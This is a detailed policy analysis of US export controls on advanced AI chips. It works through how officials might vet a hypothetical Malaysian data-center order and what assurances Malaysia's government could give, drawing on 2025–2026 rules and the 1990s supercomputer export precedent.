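Before the policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse exports of H200-class chips to China and Macau. It now reviews applications case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions, including the 50 percent cap. The cap applies to the chips' total TPP, counted from the seller's first shipment of them to American customers until the application date.

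A seller that has shipped one million H200s to American customers could seek approval to export up to 500,000 to China, or about 7.9 billion TPP. That is ten times the quota the Diffusion Rule would have given Malaysia, even though BIS treats China as a far greater risk. The cap is also the same whether one Chinese buyer takes all 500,000 or 500 buyers take 1,000 each.

A ratio suits the aims BIS set for the conditions, which were to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States and to protect American access to chip factories. To protect that access, the exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them. A ratio does much less to limit what any one Chinese buyer can do, so BIS has to rely on other conditions for that, including a ban on military users and a list of certain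 foreign customers who will use the chips remotely.

The cap is easier to check than a buyer's promises because the seller's own records contain most of the evidence. In *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis advised exporters to keep a running comparison of their American and Chinese sales for each product, and said they might measure the ratio in units or in computing power. For a single model of chip, both measures should give the same ratio because every unit has the same TPP.

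The example order falls outside this policy because the chips are too powerful and are going to Malaysia. If a buyer in China ordered the same computing power in H200s, the seller would need to have shipped at least 272,800 H200s to American customers. The cap would not help the Malaysian company if it had a Chinese parent, because BIS still presumes refusal for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. A company in Shanghai could therefore get a case-by-case review for an H200 that its Malaysian subsidiary would probably not be allowed to buy.

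### The case for tiers

Tiers let reviewers spend more time on the orders where a mistake would do the most harm. If officials spent a day on each of 80 orders at the limit of the Diffusion Rule's yearly exemption, they would spend 80 working days on buyers who could not train an advanced model in any reasonable time. They could instead use those days to trace the Malaysian company's owners, lenders and customers.

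With published tiers, buyers also know what to expect. BIS said it announced three years of country quotas partly to help industry plan. A university that knows it is below the limit can order chips without hiring a lawyer, and a company planning a large data center can start negotiating with its government before it signs a construction contract.

A third benefit comes from requiring a licence everywhere, even when officials approve most applications. BIS argued in 2025 that the requirement would let it see where advanced chips were going, who would use them and for what purpose.

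### Objections to the March draft

An industry source told Axios that the March draft was "diffusion 2.0". The two schedules had a lot in common, including worldwide licensing, easier terms for small orders and a role for the buyer's government. Which was more burdensome depends on the buyer. A German company could have bought any number of chips without a licence under the 2025 Diffusion Rule but might have needed one for a few hundred under the 2026 draft. The Malaysian company would have been over its country's quota under the Diffusion Rule but could have gone ahead under the draft if its government cooperated. The industry's complaint is therefore strongest for buyers in allied countries.

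Saif Khan worked on national security under President Biden and has since joined the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. He told Reuters that the draft could help stop diversion to China and make the largest AI data centers more secure. But he considered the licence requirements too broad. Because they applied worldwide, he said, they raised concerns that the administration meant to use them as "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security".

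In a reply on X, Commerce confirmed that it was discussing new rules but said they would not resemble the Biden framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". It said it wanted to promote secure exports of American technology and was considering how to formalize the approach behind its Middle East agreements. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had both agreed to invest in the United States as part of those deals.

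That reply answers the charge that this is a second diffusion rule, at least as a statement of intent, but it tends to confirm Khan's concern. Axios also reported that President Trump sees chip exports as a bargaining tool in talks with other countries.

The Diffusion Rule used leverage too. Gibson Dunn described it as an attempt to use America's lead in chips to draw companies into an AI ecosystem that the United States and its partners could monitor. In exchange for a larger quota, the rule mostly required better security and export controls, which directly affect whether chips reach the wrong people. The March draft would have required money as well.

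An investment pledge does not obviously improve security by itself. If Malaysia paid for a data center in Texas, American officials would learn nothing about who was using 200,000 chips near Kuala Lumpur. The pledge might discourage violations, because a country with billions of dollars invested in the United States has more to lose if it breaks its word. That would work best if the country forfeited its investment after a breach, but neither Reuters nor Tom's Hardware reported such a term. New American data centers would also keep more of the world's computing power in the United States, an aim the Biden administration shared when it required American operators to keep half of their computing power there. This may strengthen the United States overall, but it does not make the chips in Malaysia any safer.

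Reuters and Bloomberg differ on what the largest orders would have required. If Reuters was right that investment and security guarantees were alternatives, the largest buyers might have been able to invest instead of giving the additional guarantees, even though a tiered system should be strictest for them. They might still have had to meet the requirements of the lower bands, such as assurances and visits. Under Bloomberg's account, the buyer's government would have had to provide both the security assurances and the money.

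## Vetting a large order under the current rules

Since November 19, 2026, the Malaysian company has needed a licence whether it orders one rack or 500. No published schedule sets how much more closely officials should review the larger order, so they decide that themselves. Most of their information comes from the seller and the buyer, who both want the sale to go through.

### Whether the order needs a licence

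In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restored its earlier licence requirements for advanced chips going to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster. Groups D:1 and D:4 cover countries that raise national security or missile technology concerns. BIS also extended the requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. BIS said when it issued the rule that the secretary of commerce can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

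The exporter in Texas can answer the question from the delivery address. Sending the racks through Singapore doesn't change the answer, because the EAR treat goods in transit as exports to the country where they will end up. Morrison Foerster notes a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way when the rule took effect, but that would cover at most the first few deliveries of an order this large.

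A rule based on destinations leaves a gap for countries it doesn't list. The Philippines is on none of these lists, so the company could build its data center there without a licence, as long as it had no parent company in a D:5 country or Macau and did not sell large amounts of computing power to customers from those places. BIS would have to notice the purchase before it could close the gap by adding the Philippines.

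The separate worldwide license requirement for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau dates from November 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule later moved this requirement into the same part of the EAR as the worldwide licensing system. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, exporters could not tell whether the older requirement still applied.

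BIS said in guidance dated May 31, 2026, that it had not. The guidance let genuine data center operators keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice, but exporters had to seek licences for new sales. The Malaysian company now needs a licence whoever owns it, but if its parent were Chinese, the application would face a presumption of refusal.

A buyer with an American headquarters or ultimate parent can avoid the review if the exporter reports the sales. The reports are monthly, and the first were due on December 1, 2026, according to the investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026).

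An American cloud company could therefore put 36,000 chips in Malaysia without a licence. American courts have more power over such a company, which is a good reason to trust it more. But its chips would face the same risk of theft from the building as the example company's, and BIS would have no application to examine before they left. The exporter also has to establish where the buyer's headquarters really is, and a registered address in Delaware is weak evidence if the managers all work in Shenzhen.

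### The 2024 programme for data centers

A licence covers a particular transaction, so a company that expands every few months would prefer a standing approval. In October 2024, BIS offered one by extending its validated end-user programme to data centers. Once BIS approved an operator and its sites, exporters could ship chips to those sites without individual licences.

The operator had to describe its customers, its physical and network security, and its plans for controlling supply chain risks. It also had to file reports and let American officials conduct on-site reviews. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decided on applications, and all four had to agree.

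The AI Diffusion Rule split this programme into the national and universal versions three months later. It is unclear whether any of the programme remains. Gayed writes that BIS removed the data center framework from the EAR, but elsewhere in the article mentions only the removal of its caps. Removing the framework would have ended operators' standing approval, whereas removing only the caps might have left approved operators with no numerical limit.

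It seems more likely that BIS removed the data center programme when it rescinded the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster names two provisions that BIS kept, and the programme is not one of them. This is weak evidence, because the programme is older than the rule and BIS could have gone back to the 2024 version. The Malaysian company has never had approval under the programme, so it needs a licence either way.

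### What goes into the file

The exporter normally applies for the licence through BIS's online system. The application names the purchaser, consignees and end user, and gives the chip type, quantity, value and intended use. Officials can ask for more information, and they have good reason to when the order is for 500 racks. The table lists what a thorough file would contain and how far officials could check it.

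| Subject | What officials can confirm independently | What rests on the applicant's word |
|---|---|---|
| End use | Whether this much hardware suits the stated purpose | What the company will actually run |
| Ownership | Directors and registered shareholders | Whether a shareholder is acting for someone else |
| Financing | Filed accounts, and loans that the bank confirms | Private agreements that give an investor control |
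| Site | Land records, satellite images, a visit | Whether all the racks will stay there |
| Power supply | The contract, if the utility confirms it | How much power other equipment will use |
| Customers | Signed contracts, if the customers confirm them | Who will rent the capacity that is still unsold |

An *end-use statement* is the buyer's written account of what it will do with the goods. A customer-service chatbot could plausibly explain an order for one rack, but not one for 36,000 chips, because no Malaysian company has enough customers of its own to need that many. The company presumably plans to rent out most of the computing power, in which case it should say so in the statement and name the main customers. Officials can judge whether the statement makes sense, but they can't confirm the plan until the company has carried it out.

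Ownership is harder to trace. Malaysia's company register shows directors and shareholders, but if the largest shareholder is a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, the register won't show who owns that holding company. Officials then have to ask the company they are vetting for further ownership documents or rely on American intelligence agencies.

They should also look beyond the ultimate parent. A Chinese investor with 30 percent of the shares and the right to choose the chief executive might not count as the parent but could still decide who uses the chips. For its new remote-access control, the Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters and data centers to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau, which would cover this investor.

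Officials can find owners missing from the share register by tracing who financed the order. At an assumed $4 million per rack, the order costs $2 billion, excluding the building. A new company can't borrow that much on its own reputation, so somebody has guaranteed the loan, paid in advance for computing power or put in the cash, and officials need to know who. They also need to read the loan terms, because a lender that can seize the racks after a missed payment could become their next owner.

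Malaysian officials could confirm much of this from their own records. On November 18, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data center operators should comply with the new restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). His statement puts some pressure on the company to cooperate, but it does not commit his government to sharing company or electricity records with American reviewers.

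### Checking the power supply

The electricity contract is one of the most reliable documents in the file because officials can check it against the utility's copy, and the utility has no obvious reason to lie. To use the contract, officials need an estimate of how much power the ordered chips would draw.

At their maximum of 1,400 watts each, the 72 GPUs in a rack draw 100.8 kilowatts. If the rack's ordinary processors, network switches and power converters add 35 percent, each rack draws about 136 kilowatts, and 500 racks draw about 68 megawatts. If cooling and the rest of the building add another 30 percent, the site needs about 88 megawatts.

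Both percentages are assumptions, and officials should ask the company's engineers for the real ones. The total does not depend much on the cooling figure. It would be 82 megawatts at 20 percent and 102 megawatts at 50 percent.

Now suppose the company's contract is for 40 megawatts. On the same assumptions, that would power 226 racks and leave 274 racks, with 19,728 chips, that the site could not power. The GPUs alone could draw about 50 megawatts, which is more than the whole supply.

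The company might reply that it plans to run the chips below full power, which operators can do. But if the rest of each rack drew as much power as before, the company would have to limit each GPU to about 365 watts, roughly a quarter of its maximum. Spending $2 billion on chips and then running them that slowly would make little sense. A second contract for more power later would be a better explanation, and the utility could confirm whether one exists.

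Officials also have to subtract the power the site already uses. If existing equipment takes 30 megawatts of a 90-megawatt supply, the remaining 60 would run only 339 of the new racks, even though the full supply looks sufficient for the order.

Comparing an order with the site's power capacity is a good way to catch a buyer who orders more chips than its building can use. It does not catch a buyer with a real 90-megawatt site who installs half the racks and sells the rest. It also does not help identify the customers, because a chip draws the same power whoever rents it.

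### Warning signs

The EAR contain a list of *red flags*, circumstances that should make an exporter suspicious of a sale. Exporters who ignore them can't claim they didn't know, because the EAR define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Some of the signs below come from that list, and others follow from the file described above.

- **The company is new and has no customers.** Developers often set up a new company for each data center, so this is common in honest projects too. Officials should look at the people and money behind it.
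- **The order is larger than the site's power supply.** The company should be able to produce a contract for the rest, with dates.
- **The delivery address is a freight forwarder or an ordinary office.** A forwarder has no use for the racks itself, so the file is missing the real end user.
- **The buyer declines installation and maintenance.** These racks are liquid-cooled and difficult to set up. A buyer who turns down the manufacturer's help may be planning to send them elsewhere.
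- **An unrelated company is paying.** It may be the real buyer.
- **The ownership changed shortly before the application.** If a parent company moved from Shanghai to Singapore in October, officials should ask whether the managers moved with it.

One of these signs alone is rarely enough to refuse a licence, but several together are much harder to explain. A new company with an unknown backer might be a young business with a private investor. If it has also ordered twice as many racks as it can power, officials should assume that some are for somebody else until the company shows otherwise.

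### The agencies and the clock

Executive Order 12981 of 1995 lets the Departments of Defense, Energy and State review any licence application that BIS receives. BIS has nine days after registering an application to make a first decision or send it to the other departments. They then have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. If a department does not reply in time, BIS can treat it as having no objection.

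Suppose Defense wants to refuse the Malaysian order and Commerce wants to approve it. The dispute goes first to the Operating Committee, where officials from the four departments discuss it and the chair, who comes from Commerce, decides. If Defense loses, it has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, a group of assistant secretaries who decide by majority vote. It can appeal again to the Export Administration Review Board, made up of cabinet secretaries, and finally to the president.

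Commerce has the advantage at the start of this procedure because its chair can overrule the other departments. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must make the first appeal in writing. Few departments would ask such a senior official to appeal over one rack, but they might for 36,000 chips. An order's size can therefore affect who makes the decision, even though the procedure has no size threshold.

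The process is supposed to take no more than 90 days, unless the dispute reaches the president. Delays that the applicant agrees to don't count toward the limit, nor does time officials spend on a *pre-licence check*, a visit or inquiry to establish that the buyer is real and reliable. If BIS would otherwise refuse the licence, time the United States spends seeking an assurance from the buyer's government doesn't count either.

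For a large order, officials may well want both a visit and an assurance. If Malaysia took six months to agree on an assurance, the application could take nine months without breaking the 90-day limit. The deadline is therefore least useful for large orders, where buyers have the most money at stake.

*Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), an analysis published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the Commerce Department as emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry. This comes as many exporters to the five countries have to prepare these applications for the first time. With less guidance beforehand, they will submit more incomplete applications that officials have to send back.

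Officials outside the four departments may also influence large cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the November rule, although neither has a vote in the ordinary licensing procedure. Writing the rule does not show that they intervene in individual applications, but a company planning a $2 billion purchase would be wise to allow for that possibility.

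### The decision

Officials can refuse the application, approve all of it, or choose something in between. If BIS intends to refuse, it has to tell the applicant why and allow 20 days for a reply. The applicant can use that time to supply a missing document, such as the utility's confirmation of a larger supply.

Partial approval suits an order that is sound but larger than the evidence supports. If the company can prove that it has only 40 megawatts of power, BIS could approve the 226 racks that the site can run and invite a new application for the rest. BIS would then avoid approving racks without proven power, and officials would not have to decide whether the company was dishonest or merely optimistic.

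Delivery in instalments also lets officials learn from the buyer's conduct. A licence normally lasts four years, which leaves time to ship one batch, inspect it and then release the next. The buyer has a strong reason to behave well, since a half-filled data center earns much less than a full one.

BIS should size the first batch by how much harm it could do in the wrong hands, with the power supply as an upper limit. Suppose the utility initially connects 30 megawatts, enough for 169 racks holding 12,168 chips. At the chip speed assumed earlier, those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 95 days. Losing that batch would be almost as serious as losing the whole order. A first batch of 50 racks would need about 321 days for the same run.

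Conditions are the most flexible choice. For the Malaysian order, BIS could require guards and access controls at the site, regular reports of the chips' serial numbers, and permission before any resale or move. It could also require the company to screen its customers.

BIS's January 2026 policy on sales to China includes an example of such conditions. The Federal Register text requires the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures", meaning checks on who its customers are, to prevent unauthorized remote access. BIS set this requirement for buyers it considers much riskier than the Malaysian company.

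The conditions differ in how much BIS has to rely on the buyer. BIS can check a limit on quantity against the exporter's shipping records in the United States. It can check a ban on resale only by finding the chips, and a duty to screen customers only by seeing the operator's records. The licence holder is the Texas server maker, which has to pass the conditions on to the Malaysian company. If the Malaysian company breaks them, American officials can punish the server maker much more easily, although it may have done nothing wrong.

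### How size affects the review

Officials can take an order's size into account wherever they have discretion. They can ask for bank letters and a site visit for 500 racks but accept a short statement for a single rack. They can send a larger order to more senior officials, split it into instalments, or make approval depend on an assurance from the Malaysian government. The November rule does not require any of these steps for orders above a certain size.

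This discretion has an advantage over the fixed tiers that BIS planned in 2025. With no fixed threshold, a buyer can't size its order to fall just below one. Officials can also treat a 60-rack order from an unknown company more strictly than a 500-rack order from an established operator, whereas a schedule based only on size would wrongly do the opposite.

However, applicants lose the predictability of published tiers. Two similar companies could receive different terms because different officials handled their cases or because one had better connections in Washington. Outsiders would have trouble finding out, since BIS keeps licence applications confidential.

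Officials can also use their discretion only if they notice that an order is large, and they may not notice if the owner has split it among 84 companies. A shared lender or power contract could reveal the connection. BIS could also ask every applicant which other companies are buying chips for the same site. It could do this without a formal size threshold, and the answers would help officials decide which buildings to inspect after delivery.

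## What the buyer's government promises

Officials could make the licence for the 500 racks depend on an assurance from Malaysia. The assurance would be useful if it committed the Malaysian government to do things that the company can't do and that American officials have no power to do in Malaysia. The company has already promised not to resell the racks or rent them to the wrong customers, so the same promise from a minister would add little.

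### What a government can do that a company can't

Customs officers can stop a shipment. In June 2026, Malaysian customs seized 72 servers containing advanced AI chips at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The cargo, worth RM52.9 million, had been declared as "computer components" and was bound for another destination in Asia. American officials could only have asked Malaysia to hold it.

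Police can question people and punish them for lying. Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, reports that in February 2025 Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies, including the data center company Megaspeed, over possible false declarations in server purchases. In June 2025, Singapore helped BIS inspect goods and documents at Megaspeed. It later gave a former Megaspeed executive a stern warning and barred her from returning for knowingly misinforming the police. The United States has since blacklisted Megaspeed and six related firms over the risk of diversion, and Singapore was still investigating in November 2026, according to Wong (2026), in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

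A government can also demand ownership papers that a company would rather keep private, and its courts can stop a lender from selling the racks after a bankruptcy.

These powers are useful only if the government knows where the chips are. On December 1, 2026, Malaysia asked the United States for the names of the firms importing advanced Nvidia chips. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). Two weeks earlier, a deputy minister had promised to review past shipments with help from customs, according to Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026). American sales records would make that review much easier, so an assurance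 should list the information each government will give the other.

Customs officers also can't inspect goods that never enter their country. Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its global revenue to Singapore, but only 1 percent of its chips are used there, according to 2025 figures that Tham cites. Most of the chips that Singapore's companies buy go straight from the factory to another country, so a promise to monitor every chip on Singapore's territory would not cover them.

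A government that wants more chips has a reason to keep its promises. Malaysia has approved 117 data center projects (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). Days before the November rule came out, banking executives said that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stalled (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). Malaysia as a whole would lose far more than the example company if Washington stopped granting licences.

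The same interest can discourage a government from looking too hard for diverted chips, because Malaysia would lose its supply only if the Americans found out. An official in Kuala Lumpur who discovered that 40 racks were missing might worry that reporting the loss would endanger every other project in the country. The assurance is therefore more reliable if American officials have a good chance of discovering the loss without Malaysia's help.

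### How binding each form is

Governments can put the same promise in several forms. A *treaty* is a written agreement that binds states under international law, whatever its title. An *exchange of letters* can have the same force. For example, Malaysia's trade minister might write to the US commerce secretary with proposed terms, and the secretary might accept them in reply. But letters can also record a political understanding that isn't legally binding, so officials have to check the wording to tell which kind they are. The 2025 trade agreement between the two countries contains both kinds of wording. Malaysia "shall" cooperate on export controls, but only "intends" to buy certain American goods.

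A *memorandum of understanding* usually records what governments plan to do without obliging them to do it. In June 1998, the Commerce Department and China's trade ministry agreed on one covering visits to American computers in China. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) pointed out that it was not legally binding. Even so, China then allowed some visits, having allowed none before.

Once a trade agreement is in force, a clause in it about chips is as binding as the rest. The clause also gives the buyer's government more to lose, because a dispute about chips could put its tariff terms at risk.

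Unlike a promise between governments, a change in the buyer country's own export law binds companies. If Malaysia signed a treaty against reexports but passed no law, its prosecutors would probably have nothing to charge a smuggler with. But if it only passed a law, it could later repeal it without breaking a promise to anyone. The strongest arrangement combines a law against unauthorized reexports with a commitment to the United States to keep and enforce it.

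Whether an assurance is legally binding matters less for chips than for many other subjects, because the United States can respond to a broken memorandum the same way it can respond to a broken treaty, by refusing further licences. In either case, it cannot easily recover chips that have already been exported.

### What the January 2025 rule asked of governments

A government had to make "satisfactory" national security commitments to get the doubled quota under the AI Diffusion Rule, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025).

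Of the three subjects the White House named, export controls and technology security affect who ends up with the chips, but clean energy does not. The subjects were also so broad that a government could "align" its export controls by copying the American chip list into its own law, or by sending officials to an annual meeting. BIS listed no qualifying government before it gave up the rule, so there is no example of what it would have accepted.

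BIS asked companies for more specific promises. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, a national validated end user had to meet the security requirements and promise not to use the chips to violate human rights, for example through large-scale surveillance. BIS could also require written assurances from other firms that owned the building, guarded it or ran its network.

Validated companies had their own allowances, so once a country's largest data center operator had qualified, the government had less reason to make promises in exchange for a bigger quota. Government assurances would have mattered mostly for medium-sized orders that were too large for the yearly exemption and came from buyers without validated status.

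### Malaysia's permit rule

On July 14, 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 for all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin, according to the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025).

The directive behind the announcement is narrower. It relies on section 12 of the act, which covers goods not on Malaysia's main control list. An exporter must notify the ministry at least 30 days before exporting if it knows or has reason to suspect that the goods will be used for a "restricted activity", which the act defines as one connected with weapons of mass destruction. The ministry then decides whether to allow the export and require a permit. The law firm Rahmat Lim concluded in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced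 AI chips* (2025) that, on a plain reading, an exporter with no such suspicion doesn't have to give notice.

Suppose the example company wants to sell 50 of its racks to a firm in Shanghai that makes shopping software. According to the ministry's announcement, the company needs a Malaysian permit, but on the law firm's reading of the act, it doesn't even have to tell the ministry. The sale would still violate American rules unless BIS licensed it, but customs officers at a Malaysian port enforce Malaysian law. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, was also unsure in *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* how closely the ministry would examine exports to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work.

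Malaysian customs seems to favor the broader reading. The Straits Times reported after the June 2026 seizure that reexporting the servers would have required a permit. But the cargo was also misdescribed, and the directive (MITI, 2025) separately warns of enforcement against false declarations. The seizure therefore doesn't show whether Malaysia would stop an honestly labelled shipment to Shanghai.

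According to Baker McKenzie, applicants for a Malaysian permit must attach a reexport licence from the country where the chips originated. For American chips, Malaysia's approval therefore depends on BIS's approval, which is very useful to American reviewers. Malaysia also copied most of its chip definitions from the EAR, so the two governments would rarely disagree about which chips they mean.

A company that deliberately breaks section 12 can be fined up to RM20 million, less than half the value of the cargo seized in June. A smuggling ring that expected to lose only one shipment in ten might accept that risk. Individuals face up to ten years in prison, a much stronger deterrent if prosecutors can find the people responsible.

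MITI described the directive as a way to close gaps while it considered adding the chips to the main control list. A year later, a notice recorded in the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026) still called them "unlisted". Adding them would remove the doubt about section 12, because exporters need a permit for every listed item, whatever its purpose. The law firm Donovan & Ho lists proposed 2026 amendments to the act among Malaysia's continuing reforms. Even if the chips were listed, the permit system would cover only those that leave or pass through Malaysia. It would not stop the company from selling racks to another Malaysian firm or renting them to a customer in Shanghai.

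### Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States

Malaysia made a much broader promise in the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (American Presidency Project, 2025), which President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed on October 26, 2025. In Article 5.2, Malaysia agrees to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and to ensure that its companies do not undermine them. It also agrees to cooperate in restricting dealings with companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that face special licence requirements.

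Singapore has been more cautious. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026 that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, though it will act against businesses that use Singapore to get around them, as Tham reported. But Singapore has already helped American inspectors visit a data center company. A reviewer might reasonably trust that record more than Malaysia's wording in Article 5.2, which does not mention inspectors.

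The wording is also ambiguous. If "in force" means in force at any given time, Malaysia has to align with the November 2026 rule, which the United States wrote a year after the signing and which restricts Malaysian companies, but if it means in force when the two leaders signed, Malaysia does not. The American commitment is looser still, because the United States "may" take Malaysia's cooperation into account when it applies its export controls. Malaysia could therefore do everything it promised and BIS could still refuse the example company's licence.

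It is unclear whether Article 5.2 binds Malaysia yet. The agreement takes effect 60 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. In late November 2026, Malaysia expected tariff talks with Washington to continue into the first quarter of 2027, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026).

Malaysian ministers have also had to defend the agreement at home. Critics called it a surrender, and the trade minister at the time told lawmakers that Article 5.1, on matching American import restrictions, required Malaysia to act only "if necessary", according to The Nation's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns*. Under Article 5.1, however, Malaysia "shall" adopt an equivalent measure or agree on a timeline for one. MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About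 the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) addresses whether Article 5.2 undermines Malaysian sovereignty. American officials should expect Malaysia to read its export control promise as narrowly as its trade minister read Article 5.1.

Anwar told parliament on December 1, 2026, that Malaysia would accept a condition that American companies making chips in Malaysia export them only to the United States, but that it would not stop Chinese companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We will not agree to conditions that go beyond this threshold." He was talking about chip factories, so his answer doesn't settle what Malaysia would promise about imported chips in a data center. It does suggest that Malaysia would resist an assurance that shut out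 Chinese investors altogether.

If Malaysia broke the agreement, the United States could act under its own laws, after consulting Malaysia where practicable. Either country can leave the agreement on 180 days' notice. A data center will run its chips for years, so Malaysia could withdraw while they were still in use. The assurance for the example order should therefore last as long as the chips are in Malaysia, even if the trade agreement ends.

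### The clauses a usable assurance needs

The directive and the trade agreement set general rules. To vouch for 500 racks at a known address, Malaysia would have to make more specific promises. The table lists six such promises and the evidence that would show whether Malaysia was keeping them.

| Clause | Evidence that Malaysia is keeping it | In the directive or trade agreement? |
|---|---|---|
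| No reexport or resale without US consent | Customs records, and the original serial numbers still at the site | Partly, and mainly for exports |
| Access for US inspectors | The dates of requests and visits | No |
| Customer screening | Customer files that match the billing records | Only cooperation on the Entity List |
| Protection against theft | An outside security audit, and proof of repairs | No |
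| Reporting of incidents | Reports that arrive before US officials hear from someone else | No |
| Consequences for violations | Prosecutions, seizures and suspended deliveries | Yes, but with low fines for companies |

The consent clause has to cover more than exports, because the company might also move 20 racks to another building, sell them to a neighbor, or lose them to a bank after missing a loan payment. Malaysia could promise that its courts and liquidators would not release the racks to a new owner until BIS agreed.

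A right to inspect needs a deadline. If Malaysia can take three months to arrange a visit, a dishonest operator has three months to bring missing racks back or borrow similar ones. A promise of entry within ten days would be much harder to cheat, and BIS could easily check whether Malaysia kept it, because BIS knows when it asked and when its inspectors got in.

The government's promise is weakest on customer screening. Malaysian officials have no better access than BIS to the ownership records of offshore companies. They can require the operator to keep customer files and punish it for false ones, but to check whether the files describe the people actually using the chips, inspectors would need the operator's technical records.

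Protection against theft covers the AI models stored in the building as well as the hardware. Malaysia could set a security standard by law and promise a police response to break-ins. An audit that found faults, followed by a second showing that the operator had fixed them, would be better evidence that the standard was working than a year without reported thefts, which might only mean that thefts went undetected.

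The reporting clause won't work if BIS suspends every Malaysian licence whenever Malaysia reports a missing server, because Malaysian officials will learn not to report missing servers. BIS could instead work with Malaysia to investigate any loss it reports within, say, three days, and suspend licences only when Malaysia conceals a loss.

The clause on consequences should name a penalty the United States is willing to impose. Cutting off all chips to Malaysia would punish more than a hundred projects for one company's conduct, and both governments know Washington would hesitate to do it. A smaller penalty, such as holding back the company's next instalment of racks, is more believable.

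Such assurances may eventually have a common text. On the day Anwar spoke, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation and said the country could shape a standard for trusted AI data centres (AsiaOne, *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres*, 2026).

An investment pledge does not belong on this list because it gives no information about end use. Malaysia pledged in the trade agreement to facilitate about $70 billion of investment in the United States over ten years, "to the extent practicable". The Gulf agreements also combine investment with security promises, and reviewers should judge the two separately there too.

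### The supercomputer precedent

The United States has tried this combination before. From the 1980s until about 2000, it used performance thresholds, groups of countries, promises from buyers and their governments, and visits after delivery to control exports of powerful computers. The best evidence on how this worked comes from the system's last few years.

In January 1996, the US government sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Tier 4 contained seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, that could buy almost nothing. Tier 3 contained 50 countries of military or proliferation concern, among them China, Russia, India and Israel. Military buyers in tier 3 needed a licence for any computer above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), while civilian buyers needed one only above 7,000. For computers between those figures, the exporter decided whether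 the buyer was civilian.

One GB300-class chip performs more than a million times as many operations per second as a 2,000 MTOPS computer, although it works with less precise numbers.

When the US government relaxed its controls on computer exports in 1996, it relied on a Stanford University study that concluded these exports could no longer be controlled. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reported that the study lacked evidence for this conclusion. Johnson (1998), in *Export Controls*, told the Senate that within two years American computers had reached Russia and China without licences, including some that exporters sent illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

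Congress responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998 by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in a tier 3 country. Commerce and four other agencies then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. Congress also required Commerce to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that went to a tier 3 country after November 18, 1997, with or without a licence.

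GAO examined the results in 1999. Exporters had sent 938 notices in about 13 months, and the agencies had objected to 101. Commerce then approved 16 of those sales, refused 6 and returned 79 without a decision, usually because the exporter had withdrawn or had not supplied more information. Nine of the objections concerned buyers who had already received computers without a licence. Some exporters avoided the review by selling a computer below 2,000 MTOPS, much as a chip buyer today might order just under a size threshold.

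The 16 approved licences all had the same conditions. The buyer could not pass the computer on without Commerce's consent, the exporter had to verify that it had been delivered and installed, and the buyer had to follow a *security safeguard plan*, a signed list of protective measures that Commerce required. Sometimes the export control authorities in the buyer's country also had to certify the plan. This certification is the nearest precedent for what BIS might ask of Malaysia, because a government was vouching for a particular machine held by a particular buyer.

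The visits went badly. In the first year, Commerce completed checks on 104 of 390 computers, or 27 percent.

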